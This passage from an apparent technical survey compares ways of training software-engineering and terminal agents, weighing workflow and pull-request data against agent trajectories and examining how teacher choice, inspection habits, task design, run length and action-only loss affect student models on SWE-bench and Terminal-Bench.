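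The 29.6% also can't be compared with the trajectory-trained students' scores. It is higher than SWE-Gym's 20.6%, but the Llama model is more than twice as large and didn't have to find the files. It was also trained on its own answers instead of a stronger teacher's, which probably lowered its score.

Researchers could build a better baseline fairly easily from the trajectories that Yang and colleagues have released. Each trajectory could become a training pair, with the issue and the files the teacher opened as input and the final patch as output. A student trained on these pairs would see the same code as the teacher but would not learn how to find it. Testing this student and a trajectory-trained one, both with and without the relevant files, would show how much of the trajectories' value comes from learning to search.

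## Combining single-step data with trajectories

A developer can also train on both formats. Workflow data are the cheaper kind, since merged pull requests already contain the answers. A model that has learned to find and edit code from such records might then need only a few trajectories to become an agent. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tested this idea on a 72B model at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. (Their first author is not the Yang who led SWE-smith.)

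### Kimi-Dev's workflow

One model takes two roles in the workflow. As BugFixer it repairs the code, and as TestWriter it writes a test that reproduces the bug. Each role first finds the right files and then edits them, which gives four kinds of training record. For the made-up page-count bug, they would look like this:

| Role and step | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| BugFixer, find files | The issue and a list of the repository's files | `catalog/paging.py` |
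| BugFixer, edit | The issue and the full text of that file | Replace `n_items // per_page` with `(n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page` |
| TestWriter, find files | The issue and a list of the repository's files | `tests/test_paging.py` |
| TestWriter, edit | The issue and the full text of that test file | Add `assert page_count(10, 4) == 3` |

The model answers each prompt in a single response, and a script passes the file names from one step to the next. The model never gets any execution results, so it can't search again if it picked the wrong file.

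Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Base in three stages. The largest was mid-training, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and uses data closer to the target task. It covered about 150 billion tokens: 50 billion from workflow records built from real pull requests, 20 billion from sequences of developers' commits (saved changes, each with a short message), and 80 billion from 20 billion tokens of synthetic data used four times.

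The next stage was SFT on long chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced while working on real issues as both BugFixer and TestWriter. The last stage was reinforcement learning on the edit step alone, since the fine-tuned model was already good at finding files. BugFixer received a reward of 1 if its patch passed the real tests, and TestWriter received 1 if its test failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix was applied.

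### Two scores that don't compare

At test time, the model writes 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue. A script discards any test that doesn't fail on the original code, then runs every patch against the tests that remain. Patch i gets the score

$$S_i = \frac{a_i}{A} + \frac{b_i}{B}.$$

Across the remaining test files, A is the number of checks that fail on the original code, and a_i is how many of those pass with patch i. B is the number of checks that pass on the original code, and b_i is how many of those still pass with patch i. The first fraction therefore rewards fixing the reproduced bug, and the second rewards not breaking working code. The patch with the highest score is chosen as the answer. This procedure resolved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

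Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on the 5,016 public SWE-smith trajectories and ran it as an agent in the SWE-agent scaffold, where it resolved 48.6% of issues. The workflow had scored 12 points higher, but it chose the best of 40 patches for each issue, whereas the agent had one attempt. With one patch and one test, the workflow resolved 48.0%, practically the same as the agent.

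Given many attempts, the agent seems able to solve more issues than the workflow. It solved 74.0% of issues at least once in ten attempts, while the workflow needed thirty attempts to reach 73.8%. The attempts don't use equal computation, though, because an agent's attempt could run to 100 turns and a workflow patch takes two responses.

An issue in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, shows where the workflow can fail. Objects of the class `Symbol` had gained an unwanted attribute because one of their parent classes no longer declared `__slots__`. In all 40 attempts, the workflow picked the wrong file, usually the one that defines `Symbol`. The agent's first fix was wrong too, but a test script showed that the attribute was still there. The agent then wrote a second script that listed every parent class, and the output led it to the faulty one, `Printable`, in a file that the issue doesn't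 mention. Yang and colleagues chose this example, so it isn't evidence of how often an agent succeeds where the workflow fails.

### Four starting points for the same trajectories

The main experiment measures how much the earlier training helps a model learn from trajectories. Yang and colleagues started from four checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model: the raw Qwen model, the mid-trained one, the one after reasoning SFT, and the final one after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned each on sets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. They also tested each checkpoint before any training on trajectories and after a single training step on the set of 100.

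The final checkpoint did best in nearly every setting. With 100 trajectories, or 2^23 training tokens, it matched the best score that the raw model reached on a single attempt. The raw model needed all 5,016 trajectories for that, or 1.5 × 2^28 tokens. The ratio is

$$\frac{1.5 \times 2^{28}}{2^{23}} = 1.5 \times 2^{5} = 48.$$

This requires far fewer trajectories but probably doesn't save money. Shen and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.52 per trajectory for SWE-smith, and at that price the other 4,916 trajectories cost about $2,600. Mid-training a 72B model on 150 billion tokens takes roughly 45,000 H100 hours at 40% of peak speed. That costs $90,000 at $2 an hour, excluding the reasoning and reinforcement learning stages. The extra training makes sense if it improves the agent more than additional trajectories would, or if many projects share the checkpoint.

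Most of the head start seems to come from mid-training. The mid-trained checkpoint did worse than the two later ones with no trajectories or only one training step, but it had caught up by 200 trajectories. Without trajectories, the reasoning checkpoint beat the final one. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have tied the final model too closely to the workflow's input and output format, which a few trajectories were enough to undo.

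The reasoning checkpoint did much worse than the other checkpoints when trained on 200 trajectories, although it did about as well as the final checkpoint at the other training sizes. Yang and colleagues suspect that it memorised a narrow set of examples, but that doesn't fit well with its normal score at 100 trajectories, which should be easier to memorise. A single bad run is at least as likely, since the experiment has dozens of combinations of checkpoint and training size and apparently only one training run for each.

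### Better first fixes and longer runs

Yang and colleagues also tested what the training before the trajectories had improved. They varied the maximum number of turns for the four agents trained on all 5,016 trajectories, and counted an issue as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The agent that started from the raw model gained little beyond about 50 turns, the one from the mid-trained model beyond 60, and the one from the reasoning checkpoint beyond 70. The agent from the final model was still improving after 70 turns. All four had learned from the same trajectories, so the difference must come from the earlier stages. Yang and colleagues attribute it to reflective habits from long reasoning. This is plausible, but a model that understands the code better would also benefit more from extra turns.

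A second test separates the first fix from later revisions. Another language model labelled each turn as exploring, reproducing the bug, editing, retesting or checking edge cases. Yang and colleagues then tested the code as it stood after the agent finished its first fix and before it retested. The counts below cover 1,500 attempts, from three runs on 500 issues.

| Starting point | Resolved at first fix | Gained afterwards | Resolved at the end | Share of attempts, % |
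|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 484 | 94 | 578 | 38.5 |
| Final checkpoint | 605 | 113 | 718 | 47.9 |

The final checkpoint resolved 140 more attempts than the raw model, and 121 of those were already correct at the first fix. The gain from later turns also rose, from 9% to 13% of the attempts still unresolved after the first fix. So the workflow training helped mostly with finding the fault and writing the repair, the two skills it covered. The use of test results improved least, as it did in the SWE-HERO experiment. Looking at the first fix does not completely separate these skills, because many agents had already run a script to reproduce the bug by then.

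The advantage also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench-Live, a set of newer issues, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, the reasoning and final checkpoints clearly outperformed the raw and mid-trained models when there were few trajectories, but the gap was much smaller with 2,000 or more.

### Simulated trajectories in the mid-training data

The synthetic part of Yang and colleagues' mid-training data included 10 billion tokens of simulated agent runs, although they describe their result as a transfer of skills from single-turn training to agents. A Qwen model explored repositories with tools for viewing files and searching by keyword, and the researchers kept runs that found at least one correct file. They inserted steps where the agent opens a wrong file and concludes that it needs no change. Then they rewrote the developers' commits as the agent's edits, with the commit messages as its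 reasoning.

These simulated runs don't execute code, so they lack the test results of a real trajectory. After fourfold repetition, they make up 40 billion tokens, which is over a quarter of mid-training and about 100 times as many as in the whole SWE-smith run. The ratio of 48 therefore compares a model that had already seen many simplified trajectories with one that had seen hardly any, so it doesn't isolate the effect of single-turn data. The paper doesn't include a mid-training run without the simulated agents, which would have shown how much they contributed.

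The later stages are a purer test because they used only single-turn records. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) estimates from a chart in the Kimi-Dev paper that, with all 5,016 trajectories, these stages raised the agent's score from about 46% to 48.6%. The gain was modest, but the later stages helped more when there were few trajectories.

Better evidence for transfer comes from a smaller experiment in which the models were not trained on agent data before the trajectories. Wang, Liang and colleagues (*Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, 2026) cut functions out of Python files and trained models to write some reasoning and then the missing code. They made 400,000 such records, totaling 2.6 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned the models on existing, unmodified trajectory sets. The table gives resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified.

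| Student | Trajectories | Trajectories only, % | Missing functions first, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | R2E-Gym | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SWE-smith | 12.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | R2E-Gym | 26.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | SWE-Lego | 31.8 | 35.0 |

All four differences are gains, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The individual figures are less certain. R2E-Gym reported 19.0% for the same 7B model trained on its trajectories alone, which is higher than either score in the first row. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the reasoning and the code in the records, so some of the benefit may come from the teacher rather than from the task of filling in functions.

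### Pull-request records and live trajectories

*daVinci-Dev* argues that Kimi-Dev's workflow records separate skills that an agent has to use together, and it introduces two kinds of data to keep them together.

The larger kind consists of records rebuilt from pull requests. Each record is a single document containing the issue, if there is one, the full text of the files the developers changed, a short summary by a language model, and the edits in commit order. For the page-count bug, the record would contain the complaint, all of `paging.py`, a summary and the new expression. The paper calls these records "contextually-native trajectories", but no action in them produces an observation. They are closer to single-shot pairs with the code in the prompt, except that the model also trains on predicting the prompt. The full set has 68.6 billion tokens, including 41.9 billion from Python projects.

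The smaller kind, "environmentally-native trajectories", are ordinary agent trajectories, recorded as GLM-4.6 worked on real tasks in SWE-agent with tools and tests that ran. The researchers kept about 18,500 runs that passed the tests and 55,500 that failed, totaling 3.1 billion tokens. They repeated the passing runs three times during mid-training, which raised the total to 4.5 billion.

The table gives resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four test runs. Any SFT that follows uses the 18,500 passing trajectories. Both model sizes start from Qwen2.5-Base.

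| Mid-training data | SFT afterwards | 32B, % | 72B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | No | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Trajectories and Python pull requests | No | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| None | Yes | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | Yes | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Trajectories and Python pull requests | Yes | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| Trajectories and all pull requests | Yes | 56.1 | 58.5 |

Without SFT, pull-request records added 7.7 points to the 72B model. *daVinci-Dev* interprets this as evidence that trajectories teach a model how to interact, while pull requests supply the knowledge it needs to solve hard issues. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gain is that the run with pull requests had ten times as many training tokens. At a batch size of 1,024 records, training on trajectories alone would have taken only about 110 steps, which may be too few for the model to learn all it could from them.

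The results with SFT support that reading. Five epochs of SFT on the passing trajectories brought the raw 72B model to 56.6%, higher than mid-training on both kinds of data without SFT. Mid-training on Python pull requests before that SFT made no difference at either size. Adding trajectories to the mid-training mix raised the 72B score from 56.5% to 57.8% and the 32B score by 0.7 points. SFT already included the passing trajectories, so the failed runs were the only new material. Gains this small could be noise, since repeating the tests doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

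### Whether the formats substitute for each other

If a model learns mostly the same things from single-step data and trajectories, the benefit of single-step data should shrink as the trajectories get better. *daVinci-Dev* includes the figures to check this for 72B models. The table compares the SWE-smith trajectories with the 18,500 passing ones from GLM-4.6.

| Training before SFT | SWE-smith trajectories, % | GLM-4.6 trajectories, % |
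|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Kimi-Dev's three stages | 48.6 | 56.2 |
| All pull-request records | 46.4 | 58.2 |

With the SWE-smith trajectories, Kimi-Dev's training added 10.6 points and the pull-request records added 8.4. With the better trajectories, Kimi-Dev's training no longer helped, and the gain from the pull-request records fell to 1.6 points. At 32B, the gain from the pull-request records also fell, from 4.7 points to 1.1.

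Kimi-Dev's 48.6% comes from Yang and colleagues' own test setup, but the raw model's 38.0% agrees well with the 38.5% implied by their fix counts. The 56.2% may slightly understate the benefit of their mid-training, because their mid-trained checkpoint isn't public and *daVinci-Dev* started from the final one, which is biased toward the workflow format. The advantage from 150 billion tokens of mid-training still doesn't seem lasting, since 18,500 good trajectories erase it.

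Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found much the same with a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens, with or without agent trajectories, which made up 10 to 15% of the full mix. Most of the rest was what they call natural data, such as whole repositories, pull requests, commit histories and build logs. They then gave every version the same SFT on 100 billion tokens, mainly for agent work.

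| Mid-training data | SWE-bench Verified, % | SWE-bench Multilingual, % | Terminal-Bench 2.0, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

After the large SFT stage, natural data alone added less than a point on SWE-bench Verified, and the trajectories added another 3.0 points. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison once and warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. They also kept the trajectories out of the SFT data, so the model had not seen them before. The result may therefore mean only that more trajectories help, even after that much SFT.

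They also found a possible reason why trajectories looked weak in the earlier mid-training mixtures. When they trained on observations as well as the agent's own turns, the score on SWE-bench Verified after SFT fell from 37.8% to 27.5% (both with an older SFT recipe). Kimi-Dev and *daVinci-Dev* both trained on observations during mid-training, so their trajectories may have been more useful than the results suggest.

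Mixing the two formats in SFT brought a small gain in a preliminary test for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA model. After SFT on trajectories alone, the model resolved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt and 62.8% in at least one of four. Adding workflow data for finding bugs, repairing code and writing tests raised those figures to 49.9% and 65.2%. The larger gain over four attempts suggests that the workflow data widened the range of fixes the model could find. The final mix contained 389,000 workflow records and 125,000 trajectories.

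The Alice AI team at Yandex also reported a gain from a mixture modelled on *daVinci-Dev*. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), they added agent trajectories and workflow-style examples to pretraining, and scores rose by 7 points on an internal benchmark and by 3 on a software-engineering evaluation. They didn't test the two kinds of data separately, so the result doesn't show which one caused the gain, but another of their experiments points to the trajectories. A checkpoint with extensive reasoning training but no tool use did much worse on most agent benchmarks than a comparable Qwen model after the same fine-tuning, and adding tool-use data to pretraining closed most of the gap.

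Single-step data therefore looks more like a one-way substitute for trajectories than a complement to them. Workflow and pull-request records can replace many trajectories, though not all, when a developer has few of them or only a mediocre teacher model. In *daVinci-Dev*, the models could work as agents straight after mid-training only if the mid-training mix included trajectories. For a developer who already has tens of thousands of good trajectories, the evidence supports adding single-step data for a gain of perhaps one or two points and spending most of any further budget on more trajectories.

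## Which parts of a trajectory teach

A developer who spends the budget on trajectories still has to choose a teacher and decide which runs to keep. The SERA experiments showed that the choice of teacher matters a lot and that strictly filtering for correct runs matters little, but they did not show what a good teacher does differently. Later experiments varied the teacher, the kind of task, the length of the runs and which tokens were used to compute the loss.

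### Four teachers on the same tasks

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers on identical tasks. (This is a different Yang from those who led SWE-smith and Kimi-Dev.) For the task collection, Terminal-Lego, Claude Opus 4.6 turned Stack Overflow questions into command-line tasks, each with input files, a reference solution and tests. The researchers kept the 15,389 of 36,846 candidates whose reference solution passed the tests in a container.

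All four teachers ran in Terminus-2, a scaffold whose only tool is a terminal. Yang and colleagues picked about 8,100 tasks that every teacher had solved, then used the same settings to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each teacher's passing runs. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the students' scores are averages over three trials. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model scored 2.5% and the 32B model 3.4%.

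| Teacher | Teacher's own score, % | Turns per run | 8B student, % | 32B student, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

A teacher's own score seems to be a poor guide to how well its runs train a student. Students did worst when trained on runs from the strongest solver and best when trained on runs from the weakest. The order isn't fully reversed, since GLM-5 came second both as a solver and as a teacher of the 32B model.

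Some of these gaps are small. One percentage point is a little less than one of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The researchers also trained three more 32B students on random samples of 15,000 runs from the collection that Pi and colleagues built, which gives a rough measure of noise. The three scored 17.2%, 17.9% and 19.9%, a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a two-point difference between two students means little. DeepSeek's 5.1-point lead over Claude is probably real, but its 1.1-point lead over GLM-5 could easily be chance.

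DeepSeek's runs have nearly twice as many turns as Claude's, so its students had more turns to train on even with the same number of runs. Claude also had an unusual advantage because it wrote the tasks, input files and reference solutions. It may have correctly predicted details that DeepSeek had to look up, which would make Claude's runs shorter and less instructive than on someone else's tasks.

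DeepSeek's runs were the hardest for the students to imitate, with a final training loss of 0.18, against 0.06 to 0.07 for the other three teachers. This is surprising because in the experiments with CodeGen and Llama, models learned best from programs that resembled their own. Yang and colleagues suggest that the high loss reflects a habit the student doesn't have yet. But training loss doesn't explain the differences among the other three teachers, whose losses are nearly equal although their 32B students differ by up to four points.

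### Looking before acting

The habit that Yang and colleagues have in mind is inspecting files and directories before changing them. They divide commands into those that only display something, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, and those that do something, such as writing a file or running a script. Their targeted observation ratio (TOR) is the share of action commands that follow an inspection of the relevant path. If A is the set of action commands in a run and O the set of inspection commands, then

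$$\text{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in A : \text{some } o \in O \text{ precedes } a \text{ and concerns its path}\}|}{|A|}.$$

An inspection counts if its path matches the action's path, contains it or relates to it directly. Listing a folder counts before creating a file inside it, and reading a script counts before running it. Here is a made-up run with seven commands:

| Command | Kind | Earlier look at the path? |
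|---|---|---|
| `ls catalog/` | Inspection | |
| `cat catalog/paging.py` | Inspection | |
| `sed -i 's/4/5/' catalog/paging.py` | Action | Yes |
| `mkdir reports` | Action | No |
| `python3 make_report.py` | Action | No |
| `cat reports/summary.txt` | Inspection | |
| `rm reports/summary.txt` | Action | Yes |

Two of the four actions follow a relevant look, so the ratio is 50%. Reading `summary.txt` counts as a relevant look for the later deletion, but not for the script that produced the file, because the script came first.

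The real ratios are far lower, at 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. This ranks the teachers in the same order as the scores of the 32B students. With only four teachers, though, a measure unrelated to teaching would match that order by chance one time in 24, and the number of turns per run nearly matches it too.

The ratio also seems to miss many inspections. About 96% of DeepSeek's runs start with a turn that inspects something, and 72% of its turns with commands include an inspection. Yet only 13.4% of actions follow a relevant inspection, so either the path matching must be strict or many actions must create files in places the agent never listed. The ratio also gives little weight to checking results. When DeepSeek inspects and acts in the same turn, it most often inspects only after acting, and that inspection counts only if another action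 on the same path follows.

### Tests of the explanation

Yang and colleagues then varied the amount of inspection in the training data. The table gives the main results. (The paper gives the score of Claude's 32B student as both 15.4% and 15.5%.)

| Runs in the training data | Number | Ratio, % | 8B student, % | 32B student, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual prompt | 8,100 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
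| Claude, told to inspect first | 8,100 | 6.6 | not reported | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek | 8,100 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek, inspection turns masked | 8,100 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek, hard tasks, high ratio | 1,100 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek, hard tasks, random choice | 1,100 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek, hard tasks, low ratio | 1,100 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek, failed runs | 2,500 | 14.1 | 3.5 | 16.1 |

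The change of prompt is the best evidence for a causal effect. The new prompt instructed Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly and to write or modify files only after checking what was there. With the same teacher and tasks, the 32B student gained 4.1 points. The prompt may well have changed more than inspection, since an agent that follows it will probably take more turns and write more reasoning. Qwen3.5-Plus had almost the same ratio as the prompted Claude, but its student scored 2.3 points lower. Still, the prompt is easy to try, and it raised Claude's own success rate on the Terminal-Lego tasks from 88.7% to 95.4%.

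Masking the loss on turns that only inspect had the largest effect, lowering the 32B score by 6.8 points and the 8B score by 6.7. The student still had all the files DeepSeek had read in its context, but it no longer learned to request them.

However, the mask may have covered more than the turns that only inspect. Those turns occur about 1.4 times per run in the full DeepSeek collection, so masking them should have left about six of the average 7.3 turns for training, but only 4.4 were left. Turns with no command occur another 1.8 times per run, which would explain most of the difference. Many of these are probably confirmations, since Terminus-2 requires an agent to confirm twice that it has finished. If the mask included them, the student also wasn't trained to end a run, and part of the drop is unrelated to inspection.

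A smaller masking experiment avoids that problem by removing the same number of turns in each arm, leaving 6.5 per run. The 32B student scored 17.2% when the mask covered half of the targeted inspections, 19.1% when it covered random inspections and 19.7% when it covered untargeted ones. The explanation predicts this order, but the 1.9-point gap between targeted and random masking amounts to fewer than two tasks. The paper's text also gives the targeted-masking score as 17.6% rather than 17.2%. Some masked turns also contained actions, so the amount of training in how to act that the student lost may have differed between arms.

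Choosing runs by their ratio gave similarly modest results. DeepSeek attempted 1,100 hard tasks five times each, and the researchers selected successful runs with high or low ratios for the same tasks. Students trained on the high-ratio runs scored 2.8 points higher than those trained on the low-ratio runs at 32B and 1.9 points higher at 8B. Students trained on randomly chosen runs scored in between at both sizes. The effect is more believable because it appeared at both sizes, but the runs may also differ in other ways that go along with careful inspection.

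Two further tests are less directly about inspection. In the first, the researchers kept 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run had produced an error message. With a fifth of the data, DeepSeek's 32B student still scored 19.1%, a loss of only 1.5 points. The other students lost between 4 and 6 points and scored between 10.5% and 15.4%. DeepSeek's advantage therefore doesn't depend on showing students how to recover from errors.

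The second used 2,500 runs in which DeepSeek failed the task, with no bad steps filtered out. The 32B student scored 16.1%, about the same as the student trained on 8,100 of Claude's successes. The 8B student barely improved on the untrained model. As with SERA, a run that ends in a wrong result can still be useful, at least to a larger student. But this result doesn't show whether the benefit came from DeepSeek's careful inspection or from something else in how it works.

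The evidence that inspection helps is fairly good, because all the interventions had effects in the same direction and two of the effects are well above two points. The evidence for this particular ratio is weaker, so a developer could reasonably ask the teacher to inspect before it edits without using the ratio to reject runs.

### Training without fixing any issues

If much of a trajectory's value lies in finding and reading files, a student could practise those skills on tasks that are much easier to set up than real repairs. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Hybrid-Gym*. They first had a language model sort the actions in successful SWE-bench runs by purpose. About 49% explored the repository, 28% checked the solution, 13% wrote it, 6% were reasoning and 5% ran existing code. An agent can practise exploring, writing and reasoning, which make up about two thirds of the actions,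 without installing the repository's software.

They designed four training tasks:

- Function localization: the agent gets a description of a function without its name, finds it and writes its documentation.
- Issue localization: the agent gets a user's issue, finds the faulty code and leaves a comment with a plan for the fix.
- Dependency search: the agent finds every function or class that a given function calls and marks each with a comment.
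- Function generation: the agent fills in the missing body of a function.

The first three need no tests of the code, because a script can check whether the agent edited the right place. For function generation, the researchers copied the function and the code it depends on into a separate script and tested it there. Two container images were enough for all 762 repositories. Preparing an example cost an average of 0.07 cents, compared with 2.32 cents for SWE-smith, though these figures exclude the teacher's attempts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 and Qwen3-235B supplied 4,470 successful runs.

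The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A run counts as loop-free if the agent never repeats an action three times in a row.

| Training data | Runs | Resolved, % | Right file edited, % | Free of loops, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 45.6 | 70.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6 | 57.8 | 76.2 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 32.4 | 75.4 | 98.2 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2 | not reported | not reported |

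Hybrid-Gym raised the resolved rate by 25.4 points, about three quarters of SWE-smith's gain, without any examples of issue fixing. Its lead over SWE-Gym is less impressive because it has nine times as many runs and newer teachers. These results, like those of SWE-ZERO, suggest that a weak student at first mostly needs to learn to navigate a repository and edit files reliably.

A comparison with equal amounts of data points the same way. Xie and colleagues trained the 7B model on 500 runs of each task:

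| Training data | Steps per run | Resolved, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.8 |
| SWE-Gym, 491 runs | 40.2 | 10.6 |
| Function localization | 29.0 | 12.8 |
| Issue localization | 52.4 | 9.6 |
| Function generation | 28.6 | 7.8 |
| Dependency search | 26.9 | 6.4 |

A model trained on localization runs, which find functions and document them, fixed slightly more issues than one trained on bug-fixing runs. The gap of 2.2 points is only 11 issues, and the runs came from different teacher models, so it would be safer to call this a tie. Even a tie is surprising, since the localization runs never change what the code does.

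### What a training task has to contain

Xie and colleagues then changed the tasks to see which features carried over to issue fixing. They scored these students on 50 SWE-bench issues that DeepSeek-V3 can solve, so each issue counts for two percentage points. They report the scores only in charts, so the exact margins are hard to state, though the directions are clear.

Removing file edits from the training trajectories was one of the smallest changes, but it had the most striking effect. In the normal function-localization task, the agent writes its text into the source file. For the comparison, the researchers moved this text to the agent's final message. The average run contains only 1.2 file edits among about 11 tool calls, yet the student's resolved rate collapsed without them. A student that hasn't learned to edit a file can't submit a fix, however well it searches. The result may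 reflect Qwen2.5-Coder's poor editing before training more than the value of edits to a stronger model.

A second experiment kept the editing but removed the search. The training problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming exercises, and each sat in a dummy repository so the student would use the same tools as in SWE-bench. These runs transferred poorly, doing worse than runs in which the agent only wrote documentation for a given function in a real repository. So neither the agent format nor practice in writing code is enough if the agent never has to work with the surrounding files.

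Task difficulty mattered too. In the simplest version, the agent renamed a function in one place. In the next, it documented a given function, and in the hardest, it had to find a function from its description and document it. The students improved with each increase in difficulty, and they also became more likely to submit a patch at all. But the hardest task also added searching, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of exploration.

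Whether a run is usable can also depend on how the teacher divides its work into turns. OpenAI's o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and called a tool in the next. A student trained on these runs produced turns that contained thoughts but no tool calls. When the researchers joined each thought to the action that followed, much the same text became useful training data. Neither test results nor a count of inspections would reveal this problem.

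Training on one run from each of 500 repositories worked better than training on 500 runs from seven repositories. Runs from the 12 repositories in SWE-bench gave no advantage, which suggests that the student model learned general habits more than facts about particular projects.

### The dispute over length

Xie and colleagues found that longer runs made much better training data, whereas Yang and colleagues found that they made slightly worse data. The two experiments define "longer" differently:

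| | Hybrid-Gym | Terminal-Lego |
|---|---|---|
| Runs compared | Shortest and longest quarter of a pool | Shortest and longest success on each task |
| Tasks | Different in the two sets | Same |
| Teacher | Probably a different mix in each set | DeepSeek-V3.2 in both |
| Student | Size not stated | 8B and 32B |
| Test | 50 easier SWE-bench issues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Effect of longer runs | Large gain | 0.8 points lower at 8B, 1.2 at 32B |

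In the Hybrid-Gym pool, issue localization supplies 44% of the runs and averages 52 steps, while the other tasks average 27 to 29. The longest quarter therefore probably consists mostly of issue localization, and the shortest quarter mostly of the other three tasks. Claude models produced all the issue-localization runs and Qwen3-235B produced all the dependency-search runs, so the two quarters probably differ in their teachers too. The gain could come from any of these differences, or from training on more tokens in the same number of runs. The single-task results are also evidence against a simple rule that longer is better, because function localization trained a better student than issue localization, though its runs averaged little more than half as many steps.

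Terminal-Lego controls for the task and the teacher by comparing the shortest and longest successes from DeepSeek's five attempts at each of 1,100 hard tasks. These averaged 8.9 and 12.2 turns. When the task is the same, a longer run has often gone wrong along the way. The longest runs had 3.8 turns with errors, against 2.7 in the shortest, and a slightly lower targeted observation ratio. The 1.2-point difference in score is about one task, so the result shows only that the extra turns didn't help noticeably.

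The two results are compatible because Hybrid-Gym compares tasks that need more steps with tasks that need fewer, while Terminal-Lego compares a detour with a direct route to the same result. Student size probably doesn't explain the difference, since both Terminal-Lego students showed the same small effect. A sensible policy that fits both results is to include tasks that require many steps, without favouring runs that took more steps than necessary.

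Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tried a third design in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B on the same DeepSeek-V3.2 runs every time, but cut each run off after a fixed number of tokens. They then gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in the first version of Terminal-Bench.

| Tokens kept per run | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
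|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Training time, hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The later parts of a run help, since successes rose by 42% as the training pieces grew from 4K to 12K. The student trained on the shortest pieces tended to stop too early, perhaps because its data seldom included a long run all the way to its end. Beyond 12K, training took 43% longer and brought no more successes. Dang and colleagues call 12K better than 16K because the student trained at 12K solved three more tasks, but the two lengths produced equal numbers of successes, which looks more like a plateau.

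Selecting parts of the long runs made them more useful for training. The student first trained on short pieces, then only on the later parts to which it already assigned a high probability. This raised the number of successes at 16K from 110 to 126, and to 122 with only half of the long data.

The high training loss on DeepSeek's runs in Terminal-Lego can be consistent with this result, although it may seem to suggest the opposite rule, that models learn more from unfamiliar data. An unfamiliar teacher may have useful habits, while the least predictable late turns within one teacher's runs may be mostly confusion. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

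### Training on actions only

Even a well-chosen trajectory contains a lot of text that a strong model may not need to copy. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained only on the actions, using as their student Nemotron-3.5 Super, a 120B open-weight NVIDIA model that already worked well as an agent. They argue that such a model fails mainly through small missteps, such as repeating a command that has just failed or declaring a task complete too soon.

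They collected 1,590 successful runs by a stronger teacher. In the resulting training records, 83% of the tokens are context, 11% are reasoning and fewer than 6% are actions. An action here is the end of the reasoning, a tool call and the marker that ends the turn, with a median length of 79 tokens. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \beta \sum_i w_i\left(e^{R_i} - R_i - 1\right),$$

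where A is now the set of action tokens in a training step. The first term is ordinary SFT on those tokens. In the second, R_i measures how far the student has moved from the original model on the reasoning in trajectory i. It is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the original model and the student assign to that reasoning. The weight w_i is the trajectory's share of the reasoning tokens, and β is 100. The penalty is zero when R_i is zero and grows in both directions.

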